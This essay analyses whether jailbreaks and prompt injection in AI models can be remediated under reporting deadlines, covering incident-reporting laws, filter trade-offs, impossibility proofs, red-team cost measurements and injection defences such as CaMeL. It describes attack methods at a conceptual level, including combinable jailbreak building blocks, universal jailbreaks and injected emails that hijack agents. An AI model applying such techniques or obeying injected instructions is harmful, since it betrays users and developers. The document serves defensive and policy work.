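A jailbreak is none of these in itself. The last item concerns a model deceiving its developer, but in a jailbreak the user does the deceiving. That leaves harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

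The oversight condition excludes many attacks. If a criminal directs a jailbroken model step by step through a break-in that causes $2 billion in damage, the attack has human oversight and probably isn't reportable. The spying campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, before the law took effect, probably wouldn't have qualified either, because people were directing it and nothing in the public account suggests damage on that scale.

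The 24-hour limit does not help much, because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. If a developer learned that someone had jailbroken its model and was preparing an attack with it, the text would not clearly require a report until harm had occurred, though a responsible developer would call the police anyway.

The law does handle one problem with severity scores well, because it prevents developers from excusing their own jailbreaks by citing one another's. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model (a broad, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the public source, but not a rival's jailbroken chatbot.

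New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of an incident but allows only 72 hours to report one, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe it has, which makes it harder to gain time by leaving an investigation unfinished. Fines for failing to report start at $1 million and go up to $3 million for later violations. In California, the maximum is $1 million per violation, and the penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

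An earlier version of the New York law came much closer to covering jailbreaks. According to the National Law Review, its reportable events included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" and unauthorized use of a frontier model. A universal jailbreak that criminals were using could plausibly have qualified as either. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that replaced this wording with California's, so the broader version never took effect.

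Evidence reported under SB 53 would not reach the public in a usable form. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals each year. The office can pass individual reports to the federal government, so an agency like CISA could in theory receive them. Members of the public can also report incidents in both states, though they will rarely have the logs. DWT warns that the federal government may challenge both laws because it wants to limit state regulation of AI.

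#### The EU code of practice

Outside experts, including Samwald, Bengio and Schaake, drafted the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its ninth commitment sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, depending on what happened. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They have ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

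The count starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that for disruptions of critical infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough. This threshold suits jailbreaks because the developer can often see the request but not the damage, and may need months to be certain.

The code also has a lower threshold than the American laws. It doesn't require 50 casualties, and it covers attacks directed by a person. The 2025 spying campaign might well have required a report within five days, as a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. But the code still requires harm, so if thousands of people were using a universal jailbreak and nobody could yet connect it to a victim, there would be no serious incident to report.

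Even the scope of the existing reporting duty is uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The EU's AI Office can, however, demand information without waiting for a developer to decide that an incident is serious enough to report. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

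#### Sharing between developers

The channel that most clearly covers jailbreaks is private. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, gives jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability. Members can share a jailbreak before anyone has used it for harm, and the brief sets no time limit. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, some of what it plans to develop from the exchange is too sensitive to publish.

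The brief distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, which is formal notice to an authority after a defined event, and from incident response, which is containing the damage. It warns that a duty to report does not necessarily give anyone the capacity to respond. It also argues that companies should share near-misses and early warnings voluntarily, and that sharing should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less.

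The Forum's members have an interest in that conclusion because they would have to do the reporting, but the concern is reasonable. If telling a competitor about an exploited jailbreak started a 14-day clock, a developer's lawyers would want to review the message before it was sent, and the competitor would learn about the attack later. But under the Forum's approach, the companies with the best evidence of exploitation would exchange it where no authority could act on it. A possible compromise is to base a duty to report on what a developer finds in its own logs, whether or not it shares the finding.

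Anthropic has promised the US government something close to this. It says that when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will quickly investigate, notify the appropriate officials, and share the new safeguards so that they can test them. It will also give them its threat reports before publication. This commitment covers more than any of the laws because it applies even if nobody has been hurt. However, Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and it promises to act "quickly" without setting a deadline.

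## Whether a jailbreak can be fixed

CISA lists a software flaw only when a clear remedy exists. It is less obvious that jailbreaks have one. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, while Anthropic doubts that any model can ever be fully jailbreak-proof. Both may be right, because the first claim is about a particular reported technique and the second is about every technique anyone might invent. A deadline would apply only to reported techniques. But most of what developers call a fix is mitigation, because the model could still produce the harmful answer.

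### What a developer can do

The fastest response is to ban the accounts using the jailbreak. This takes minutes once the developer has identified them, although that may take days. The jailbreak still works for everyone else, and for banned users who open new accounts. Bans don't affect legitimate users unless the developer bans them by mistake, and security researchers are probably most at risk of this because their work looks like an attack.

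Changing the system prompt is nearly as quick. An engineer can add a warning about the technique and have it running within a day. But the warning is only more text in front of the user's text. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) found that when they gave Llama 2, an old open-weight model, a standing instruction to behave well, an attacker needed only about one more sentence to make it behave badly. Developers can now train models to rank the system prompt above the user's text, which presumably helps. The added instruction applies to every conversation, so a poorly written one makes the model more cautious with everyone. It also doesn't reach customers who write their own system prompts.

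A more thorough response is to add a classifier or retrain an existing one. The developer collects examples of the jailbreak, generates variations on them, trains the classifier to recognise them, and chooses how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic took about two weeks to do this for Fable 5. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked ordinary coding requests more often. Careful testing can take longer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes running a new Anthropic classifier alongside real traffic for a month to measure how often it would refuse requests. A retrained classifier can still miss rewordings that its training examples didn't cover.

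Retraining the model is slower. The developer trains it to refuse the jailbreak and then has to check everything else it does, because the training changes weights the model also uses for ordinary work. This probably takes weeks, and many developers may prefer to wait for the next release. Customers who built products on the old version then have to test the new one.

A new version can also fix one weakness and leave others. Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5, for FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Ten jailbreaks built by an expert worked reliably on Grok 4.3 for biological requests, and none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas tested, Grok 4.5 had about as many reliable jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The tests can't show whether safety training or some other safeguard made the difference.

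A developer that can't wait for retraining can restrict the model by refusing more borderline requests, sending a whole category of requests to a weaker model, switching off a tool, or limiting a feature to vetted customers. Some of these measures depend on a classifier recognising the topic, and a good jailbreak may get past that too. Switching off a tool or vetting customers doesn't require reading the prompt, so it works even if the developer hasn't understood the jailbreak. These restrictions also make the model less useful to people who were using it for something harmless.

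The last resort is to withdraw the model. A developer can do this within hours, and nobody can jailbreak a hosted model that isn't running. It is also the only remedy on this list that every user notices. According to *Capability is closing the open closed gap*, a report by the security company F5, nobody could use Fable 5 for 18 days. People who want harmful help can meanwhile try another company's model. Withdrawal isn't possible for open-weight models, and F5 contrasts one whose jailbreak still works with Fable 5, which came back with a new classifier.

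These measures work best together. A developer can ban accounts and restrict a feature on the first day, replace the classifier some weeks later, and use what it has learned to train its next model. A three-day deadline could reasonably require the bans and the feature restriction, but not the training of a new model.

### Why blocking is not closing

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to use a jailbreak, and the attempts are independent of one another. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

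1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

As an illustration, not a measurement of any product, if a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the filter stops 99.9%, that chance falls to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to about 63%. Cutting the filter's failure rate to a tenth therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That may be enough to stop somebody typing by hand, but a program can make the extra attempts for very little money.

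Real attempts are not independent, so 63% could be too high or too low. If a retrained classifier has learned to recognise the technique in general, 100 rewordings may all fail for the same reason, and 63% is much too high. If it has only learned the wording of its examples, an attacker who finds one version that works can keep using it. Attackers also learn from refusals, so the hundredth attempt is likely to be better than the first.

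Bans make repeated attempts harder. If the developer closes an account after ten blocked attempts, each account gives the attacker just under a 10% chance of succeeding, so the attacker will need about ten accounts on average. Getting that many is hard if each account requires a verified identity, but easy if an email address is enough.

The number of answers the attacker needs also matters. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who needs one answer would need about 100 attempts on average, and one who needs 20 detailed answers to build a weapon would need about 2,000. A universal jailbreak removes most of that work because, once found, it works for nearly all the questions. A filter can therefore let through a fair number of individual answers and still be useful, provided that no single technique gets past it reliably.

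### What a stricter filter costs

A filter can be right about almost every request and still block mostly harmless ones, which is a problem for the obvious fix of making it stricter when it misses attacks. For example, a service might handle ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attempts to get seriously harmful help. If its filter stops 99% of those attempts, ten get through. If it also wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, that is about 5,000 a day, or five out of every six requests it blocks.

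Suppose the developer tightens the filter to meet a deadline. Five harmful requests get through each day instead of ten, but the false alarms double to 10,000. For each additional harmful request it stops, the filter also blocks 1,000 more innocent people from getting an answer. That may be justified if the harmful request is for help with a biological weapon, but not if it is for a rude joke.

The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. If all 5,000 of the original false alarms fall on 100,000 requests from biologists and security professionals, those users have 5% of their requests refused, and other users are unaffected.

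The traffic in this example is invented, but 0.05% is the share of real requests that Cunningham and colleagues' newest classifier would have refused in December 2025. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 38,000 more a day on the same imaginary service. When they ran the older design with their own settings, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so much of the drop seems to come from how they trained and adjusted the classifier rather than from a better design.

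### What the impossibility results prove

Several researchers have tried to prove that no defence against jailbreaks can be complete. Their results rest on different assumptions, and some prove less than their summaries suggest.

#### Safety training

Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. The ill-behaved part has a weight, α, which safety training makes small but, they assume, never zero. Another quantity, β, measures how different the two parts' sentences are. A prompt can shift the balance between the parts, much as evidence shifts the balance between two hypotheses. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is always a prompt that brings the model's behaviour within a small distance ε of the ill-behaved part's, and that its length in sentences need be no more than

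(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Experiments on Llama models gave estimates of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. If ε is 0.01, the formula gives a prompt of about one to seven sentences. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad behaviour ten times rarer adds less than half a sentence to the prompt an attacker needs. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix a jailbreak by safety training alone.

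They prove similar results for some other defences. If the developer adds a protective system prompt, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the system prompt's length. If the developer generates several answers and shows the user the best, the attacker again needs only a slightly longer prompt.

The result depends on the model being such a mixture. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the ill-behaved part from a real model, so they used a copy trained to behave badly instead. The behaviours they tested, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, also have little to do with weapons.

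Even if the mixture is a good description, the theorem leaves several defences possible. It doesn't apply to behaviour that the model cannot produce, for instance because it never learned the necessary facts. Limiting prompt length could help in theory, though a limit of a few sentences would make the model useless. The theorem also doesn't cover separate classifiers, which can block any answer the model produces.

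#### Filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) is about classifiers that are separate from the model. Its main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts before they reach the model. The theorem assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model, which is usually why a developer wants a filter, and that it can't see inside the model. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that nobody can open without doing a set amount of computing.

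Under those assumptions, they show how to construct a model that no such filter can protect. The harmful instructions are in a time-lock puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The theorem proves that such models exist, not that Claude or ChatGPT is one. Ball and colleagues admit that their model behaves in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, through a flaw that people had considered a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason not to rely on prompt filters alone, though one theft doesn't show how often such weaknesses become real.

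They also prove that output filters can fail even when they have more computing power than the model. The theorem covers cases where harm is hard to recognise from the text, such as a long business plan that subtly excludes certain kinds of customer. They point out that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Detailed instructions for a nerve agent are probably closer to the easy case.

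Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters that have no access to the model's internals. Cunningham and colleagues' newest classifier has some access through its probe, so the theorem about prompt filters doesn't directly apply to it. Attackers may still be able to break it, but its design suggests that developers can avoid the limit the theorem describes.

#### The NIST proof

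In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev (2025), a NIST scientist, gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. It builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

Vassilev starts with a policy that blocks an infinite set of prompts and a checker that can verify proofs about them. He then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many of the blocked prompts. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of one such statement. Then a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified proof, and output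 the prompt. That program would be short, because it would contain only a fixed part and the number *n*, and even a million takes only 20 bits to write down. But the proof says that only long programs can output that prompt, which is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof.

This argument shows that the checker will miss some truths about how long a program must be to print a prompt, but not that it will miss a harmful request. A safety classifier doesn't need to compute the length of the shortest program that prints its input. The policy also already blocks the prompts used in the proof. The theorem would apply equally to a filter that blocked everything, which would be impossible to jailbreak, so it doesn't establish that some prompt will always get through.

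Vassilev also gives a version of his argument for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a developer could in principle list every harmful one. Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to do this, but this is a practical argument about the richness of language and doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems.

NIST's practical advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the proof. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks and updating guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. According to Vassilev, the aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

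These results count against requiring a developer to guarantee that no version of a jailbreak will ever work again, but a developer may still be able to stop a technique it knows about. Governments similarly require agencies to patch software flaws that attackers are using, even though nobody expects software to be free of flaws.

### How much safeguards raise the cost

Adaptive attackers have beaten many published defences, and the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that an automated attack can produce universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. When setting a deadline, it is therefore more useful to ask how much work a safeguard adds for an attacker than whether it can be beaten.

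#### Constitutional classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, paid people to attack four versions of the company's classifiers. The attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

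| Version | Attackers' queries | Serious breaks | Queries per break | Computing cost, compared with the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 100% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 150% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 27.8% |
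| Probe of the model's internal activity first, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks found in the older design got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Nobody got answers to all eight from the newest version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

The cost has clearly fallen, but the gain in security is less certain. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce between three and four serious breaks on average, so even if the newest version were no better, it would have about a 12% chance of showing one or none. The questions and payments also changed between some of the rounds. The third version looked equally sound in the paid programme, where nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that answered everything. A footnote adds that experts outside the programme did find universal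 jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools, so test results depend on the testers as well as the safeguard.

Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two techniques that exploited weaknesses in the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly in normal use, but only 49% under one technique and 32.3% under the other. An authority shouldn't count on this effect, because the loss disappears as models become more capable, according to newer research cited by Timm and colleagues.

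#### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures safeguards by how long the Institute's experts need to break them, and finds a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute, Davies describes a comparison of this kind in which the earlier model took about ten minutes to break and the later one took over seven hours.

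The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. That fairly describes what the later model's developer achieved, but it partly compares two different tasks. Davies explains that his team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew. For the later model, the team presumably had to find something new. The ten minutes measure how long it takes to use an unpatched technique, and the seven hours how long it takes to replace a patched one. This is rather encouraging for somebody deciding whether to require patches, because it suggests that blocking known techniques adds hours to an expert's work.

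Protection varies by type of request and by company. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes on other kinds of harmful request. Across companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. His team had broken every model it had tried, and he expects attackers to keep improving.

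#### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Timm and colleagues explain how FAR.AI put a price on jailbreaking each model. They broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, most of them from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. Each combination first had to succeed on half of a small sample of harmful requests, then on half of a larger one. They tested the combinations that passed on all 72 requests in an area such as biology or cyberattacks, and counted any that succeeded on at least 75% as a universal jailbreak. The results for the newest models, from July 2026, follow.

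| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked reliably on Grok 4.5 in at least one area. A developer of such a model would gain little from a deadline for fixing one listed jailbreak, because attackers would have hundreds of others. A new universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would be rare, and attackers could not easily replace it once it was blocked. Deadlines for individual jailbreaks therefore make the most sense for the best-defended models, and badly defended ones need to meet a general minimum standard first.

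The prices are rough. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, calculated from the testers finding nothing. The $14,000 figure also leaves out attacks that search for weaknesses by trial and error against the live model, because running them on this scale would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues say that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the figure is least reliable for the two models that did best. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate, which could make the prices too low. But the automatic grading missed about 24% of real jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample, so the true counts are probably higher.

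*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness the tests found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Gleave, introduces him as someone who until recently doubted that effective defences were possible. However, the companies with the strongest safeguards had been working on them for more than a year, so a poorly defended developer could not copy that work in 14 days.

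### What "remediated" could mean

If a deadline can't require a permanent fix, it has to require something that a tester can check. There are at least four candidates.

| Meaning of "remediated" | How to test it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The reported prompt no longer works | Send it again several times | Users can reword it |
| The technique rarely works, however the user words it | Try several hundred varied rewordings | The result depends on how varied they are |
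| Getting the same harmful help takes much more work | Give experts or an automated tool a fixed budget | The result depends on the testers' skill |
| Nobody can get that help from the product | No test could establish this | A developer could be sure only by withdrawing the product |

Developers already do the first of these without any deadline. Timm and colleagues adapted published prompts instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts. The underlying technique usually still worked in a new form.

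The second meaning seems the most practical for a single listed jailbreak. An authority could require, for example, that the technique succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts. If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and all fail, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts with no successes. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts for its leaderboard, so tests of this size are feasible. Making the attempts independent is again the difficulty, since 300 near-copies of one prompt provide hardly more evidence than one. The tester would need to combine the technique with many others, as Timm and colleagues' tools do.

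The required rate should be much lower than the 75% that defines a universal jailbreak on the leaderboard. If a developer reduced a technique's success rate from 80% to 70%, FAR.AI would no longer count it as universal, but an attacker would barely notice the difference.

For the most severe jailbreaks, the authority could add a test of the third kind. It might give a team of experts 20 hours to restore the help the jailbreak gave, starting from the original technique. This is closer to what the public cares about, because an attacker whose technique is blocked will try another. It is also harsher on the developer, which could block the listed technique perfectly and still fail because a different one works. Expert time is scarce, but automated testing may be a reasonable substitute for much of it. Across the two weaker models on the leaderboard, random combinations and the expert's choices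 revealed almost the same weak areas.

Any of these tests needs a matching test of harmless requests. Otherwise the easiest way to pass is to block everything that resembles the jailbreak, and the result would not show the harm to ordinary users. The authority could ask the developer to report how often the model refuses a fixed set of legitimate questions in the same field, before and after the change. A limit on the increase in refusals might be too rigid in an emergency, when a few days of over-blocking could be justified.

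The tester should also withhold some of the prompts. If the developer has all of them, it can train its classifier on the test, and a pass will then show only that the classifier has learned those examples. Rewording the prompts for each retest would also avoid this, as would changing testers from time to time.

A passing result can't be permanent, because a new version of a model can be weaker than the old one in some areas, as Grok 4.5 was. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a report on models' safeguards, suggests that companies publish the success rate of each family of attacks with every release, and hold back a release that does worse against the most effective ones. An authority could similarly require a retest of every listed jailbreak whenever the developer replaces the model or its classifiers. It would also need to retest on a fixed schedule to catch unannounced changes. An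 entry would then record that the technique succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts on a certain date, and the authority would reopen it if a later test found a rate of 1% or more.

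## Whether prompt injection can be fixed

A jailbreak does harm through the model's answer, so a developer has to stop the model from giving it. In a prompt injection, the harm usually comes later, when an assistant sends a message, opens a link or deletes a file on an attacker's instructions. A defence can therefore still block the action after the model has followed the attacker's text. Programmers dealt with an older kind of injection by changing the software, and many security people hope to deal with prompt injection the same way.

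### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. When a customer types a surname into a shop's search box, a badly written website pastes the surname into the middle of a command and sends the whole text to the database. If the customer types something worded like a command, the database may run it and return everyone's records.

Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the value for the blank, such as a customer's surname, separately. The database treats that value only as text to search for. If an attacker types a command there, the database looks for a customer whose surname matches that text. This works however the attacker words the command, because the programmer doesn't have to recognise attacks.

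David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no equivalent of such a blank, because it reads instructions and data as one run of text. Developers can mark part of that text as data, or train the model to rank its instructions above anything in the data. Both make attacks harder, but the marks are just more tokens, and training only makes the model more likely to respect them.

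He prefers to compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not using a model for any job where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

SQL injection can be fixed, but it remained a problem for a long time. Researchers described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults have since made it rare. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches as companies build models into most of their applications, with no complete fix to end it.

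OpenAI, which sells such applications, largely agrees. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its web browser with a built-in assistant, the company compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it unlikely ever to be fully "solved". At a conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

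Adir Gruss, a co-founder of the security company Aim Security, was somewhat more hopeful in 2025. He thought either the models or the applications around them could be redesigned to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. He and David C may disagree less than they seem to, because David C doubts that anyone can fix the model but also recommends changing the application.

### Training models to ignore injected text

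A fix could target the model's tendency to obey text it should only read, which developers have already reduced a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original task. It then used the attacker, GPT-Red, to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

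One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" injections, even though GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios in a test on GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. But Sol was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the 0.05% rate is weaker evidence of how well it would resist different kinds of attacks.

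The success rate is higher for "indirect" attacks, which are hidden in material that an agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average of 3.77% for Sol. This figure is more relevant because David C's example of the doctored CV is an indirect attack. If the rate held in the real world, an attacker who planted instructions in the mailboxes of 1,000 people with such an assistant could expect about 38 successes.

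*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated. A developer that promised to train against every reported injection by a deadline could therefore keep its promise without making the model safer.

The product built around a model can affect the risk of prompt injection more than the model itself does. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

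If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached 99% within about 25 attempts, so some of the test scenarios must have been far harder to attack than others.

Anthropic later did better with a browser agent. Attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments, though this can't show that no attack exists. An authority could set a maximum rate at which the model obeys injected instructions and test it much as it would for a jailbreak, but it could not order anyone to install a version without the flaw.

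### Limiting what an obedient model can do

Fixes can also target the product's design, which determines how much harm a model can cause when it obeys an injected instruction. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous if an attacker controls it. For example, an email from a stranger is a source, and the ability to send data to an outside address is a sink.

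Willison (2025) has a similar rule for data theft. A product is exposed if it combines private data, text from untrusted people and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that summarises web pages but can't read the user's mailbox gives an attacker little to steal. One that reads the mailbox but can't contact the outside world can't pass anything on. An attacker could still make it delete the user's messages, so removing one of the three protects only against data theft.

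#### Permissions, exits and confirmations

The simplest limit is on permissions. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company wouldn't let a stranger search its files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search them either. Ordinary code enforces the rule, so clever wording has no effect on it.

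OpenAI makes the same point using the example of a customer service worker who can give refunds. Customers will lie to the worker, human or AI, and some of the lies will work. The company therefore has a separate system that caps refunds. If the cap is $50, an injected instruction to refund $5,000 fails even when the model obeys it.

A developer can also check what the assistant sends out. ChatGPT has a check called Safe Url, designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transmission. OpenAI argues that this works better than screening incoming text, because a well-written injection looks like ordinary correspondence and is as hard to spot as a lie. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked in half of OpenAI's tests.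 Checking outgoing data is easier, although such a detector can presumably also miss things.

Sometimes only the developer can stop stolen data from leaving. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an injection against ChatGPT's research agent that succeeded in all of the researchers' repeated controlled tests. The data left from the service's own computers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and machines might not have detected the theft. A deadline for the company would have been useful only as an order to disconnect the agent from its mailboxes.

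Confirmation steps require a person to approve an action before the model takes it. OpenAI's Atlas browser is designed to ask before the agent completes a purchase or sends an email. It also has a logged-out mode, in which the agent can't use the accounts the user has signed in to. In an OpenAI demonstration, an agent that was supposed to write an out-of-office reply instead sent the user's resignation to the CEO because of an injected email. Anyone who read a confirmation request for that message would refuse it, but people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, and the step then provides very little protection.

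#### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A more ambitious approach is to design the product so that untrusted text can't influence which actions it takes. David C calls the CaMeL system one of the first major examples. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

CaMeL uses two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the address in Bob's last email and send him a document. The first model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address, and sends the document there. A second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it can't use any tools. If Bob's email contains hidden instructions, they reach only the second model, which can't act on them.

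The hidden text could still cause the second model to return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy, such as a rule that confidential documents may go only to people who already have access to them. If the address came from an untrusted email and the policy doesn't allow the action, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

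This resembles a parameterised query, because the program is complete before the untrusted text is read. The model can still confuse instructions with data as easily as before, but the product no longer relies on it to tell them apart.

CaMeL makes agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents, it completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended system could do. The losses probably matter most for requests such as "do what this email asks", where the right action depends on the untrusted text. Somebody also has to write the policies, and overly strict ones will produce many confirmation requests. CaMeL also doesn't stop an injection in an email from making a summary of that email false.

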